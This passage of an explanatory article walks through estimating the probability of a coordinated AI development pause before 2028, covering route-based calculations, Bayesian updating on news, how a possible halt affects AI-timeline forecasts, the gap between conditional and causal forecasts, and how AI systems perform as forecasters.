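A proposal from the companies is fairly likely because the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace on 12 September (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). A signed pact is much less likely. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned four days later that acting on the agreement would be harder than reaching it. Within days, subscribers had also sued the companies, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. That legal risk is one reason the table gives a pact a much better chance of being signed if the White House asks for it. But Trump opposes a slowdown, so the White House is unlikely to ask unless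 there is an incident.

The three routes can overlap, since companies might be negotiating a pact of their own when the White House asks for one. To avoid counting the same future twice, the forecaster works out the chance that every route fails and subtracts it from 1. With a serious incident, the chance of a pause is 1 − (0.9595 × 0.9125 × 0.97), or about 15%. Without one, the same calculation gives about 2%. Weighting these by the 30% and 70% chances of the two futures gives

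0.3 × 15.1% + 0.7 × 2.0% ≈ 5.9%

Adding the routes' weighted chances would have given 6.1%. The difference is tiny because every route is unlikely. If three independent routes had chances of 40%, 30% and 20%, adding them would give 90%, but the chance of a halt by at least one route would be 66%.

Forgetting that each step depends on the ones before it is a worse mistake. A forecaster who thinks rivals generally have a 10% chance of signing such a pact, and uses that figure in every row, would cut the estimate for the White House route after an incident from 8.8% to 1.3%. But by that stage the president has asked for a pause and people may have died, so the general figure no longer applies. Long chains are especially vulnerable to this mistake, because enough steps can make almost anything look impossible.

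The estimate depends heavily on the chance of a serious incident. Doubling that chance to 60% raises the estimate from 5.9% to 9.8%, and halving it to 15% lowers the estimate to 3.9%. Halving the chance that a signed pause verifiably lasts 90 days has a larger effect, lowering the estimate from 5.9% to 3.0%, because a halt requires that step whether or not there is an incident.

### Updating on news

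On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining. To update, the forecaster compares how likely this news was if a coordinated pause is coming with how likely it was if none is. Suppose the chances were 30% and 20%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. The forecaster multiplies the odds by this ratio:

prior odds: 0.06/0.94 ≈ 0.064
new odds: 0.064 × 1.5 ≈ 0.096
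new probability: 0.096/1.096 ≈ 8.7%

The ratio is modest because, although Anthropic's willingness to give up time in the race makes a pact more plausible, the company asked rivals for nothing in return. The update also applies only to people who did not already know about the delay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had disclosed it in its share prospectus in October. Anyone who read about it then should hardly have changed their estimate in November.

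On 3 December the White House published the dates it had agreed with the companies for auditors, board reviews and internal controls. None involved a pause, according to Reuters's summary. A forecaster might have given this outcome a 95% probability if a coordinated pause is coming by 2028 and 99% if not. Because the news was likely either way, the ratio of these probabilities is close to 1 (0.96), and the estimate falls only from 8.7% to 8.4%.

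By contrast, suppose OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public pact to stop training at a numerical limit. If the chance of such a pact were 50% when a coordinated pause was coming and 2% otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 25 and the estimate would rise to about 70%.

### What a possible halt does to forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress leave out the chance of a halt. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published for the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gave forecasts that were "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". At that time Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. By November every member of the team thought that such an AI would probably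 arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

They made the change mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. Mother Jones reports that others doubt the evidence is strong enough, partly because Anthropic withheld the most important data as commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that pacing or a pause would lengthen these timelines.

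To turn a forecast of this kind into an overall one, the forecaster needs the chance of a halt and the chance of the milestone if a halt happens. Suppose a milestone has a 40% chance by some date without a halt and 20% with one, and the chance of a halt is 15%. Then

0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 20% = 37%

An unlikely halt cannot change an overall forecast much, even if its effect would be large. Here, the possibility of a halt lowers the forecast by three points. It would lower the forecast by only six, to 34%, even if a halt made the milestone impossible.

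The 15% has to refer to a halt that is big enough to matter and comes before the milestone. A coordinated three-month pause might delay a milestone by about three months, or less if developers used the time to prepare. A pause in late 2028 could not delay a milestone reached in 2027. So when the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines, it also shortened the period in which a halt could affect them, although alarm at faster progress may make a halt more likely.

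Forecasts that assume no slowdown are also hard to score, because if a halt comes, they no longer apply and nobody can say whether they were right. The assumption needs resolution criteria as much as the milestone does, or forecasters can blame pauses when the milestone fails to arrive. People could already dispute whether Anthropic's six-week delay is a "substantial deliberate slowdown".

### Conditional forecasts are not causal ones

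A forecast conditional on a halt covers only the futures in which a halt happens, and these probably differ from the others in more than the halt. Governments and companies are more likely to stop when AI is advancing quickly, and rapid progress also makes the milestone more likely. The 40% and 20% therefore don't show that stopping would halve the chance of the milestone.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, with these chances:

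| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt | 29% | 1% | 15% |
| Milestone if nobody halts development | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Milestone if somebody halts development | 36% | 4% | 20% |

In this example, a halt roughly halves the chance of the milestone whether progress is fast or slow, but nearly all the halts happen when progress is fast. The milestone arrives in 35% of futures with a halt and also in 35% of futures without one, because progress is more often slow in futures without a halt. Someone who compared the two conditional forecasts would wrongly conclude that a halt had no effect.

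The overall chance is also 35%, two points lower than the 37% from the earlier calculation, although the averages are the same. The earlier method works only if the 40% is the chance in futures where no halt happens. When forecasters imagine that everyone develops AI as fast as possible, they include fast futures in which somebody would in reality have called a halt. Readers can't always tell from a published forecast which assumption the forecasters made.

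In a 2026 example from Astral Codex Ten, a forecaster might correctly say that the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections, because a bad economy could be the reason they win. That would not mean that voting for them harms the economy. A forecaster can get closer to a causal forecast by holding other conditions fixed, as the table does with the speed of progress. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but not for an AI. Even then, the comparison can mislead if the conditions are poorly chosen.

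### How well people and AI systems handle conditionals

AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that they were level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, Hindustan Times reports. One question that season was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the development of data centres.

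AI systems that do well on ordinary questions may not do as well on conditional ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, when the institute tested this about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the idea. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse at conditionals than the best human forecasters, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person. A better test was under way.

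There is also little evidence about people. Prediction markets seldom offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund traders if the condition never occurs. Causal forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can rerun 2028 without the halt. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This will show whether a forecaster can tell cause from coincidence in a game, but the real world may be harder.

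A question about a halt before the end of 2028 also covers a much longer period than the four-month Metaculus Cup. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, believes that human judgement still has an advantage over AI when forecasting years ahead, though AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

AI progress has been unusually hard for both human and AI forecasters to predict. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among their failures and suggests that the usual method, adjusting slightly from a base rate, may work worse for AI than extrapolating from a big idea such as scaling laws. Company decisions and treaties may be more like the political events for which base rates have worked well. But if forecasters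 keep underestimating how fast AI advances, they will probably also underestimate how soon companies and governments will have a reason to stop.
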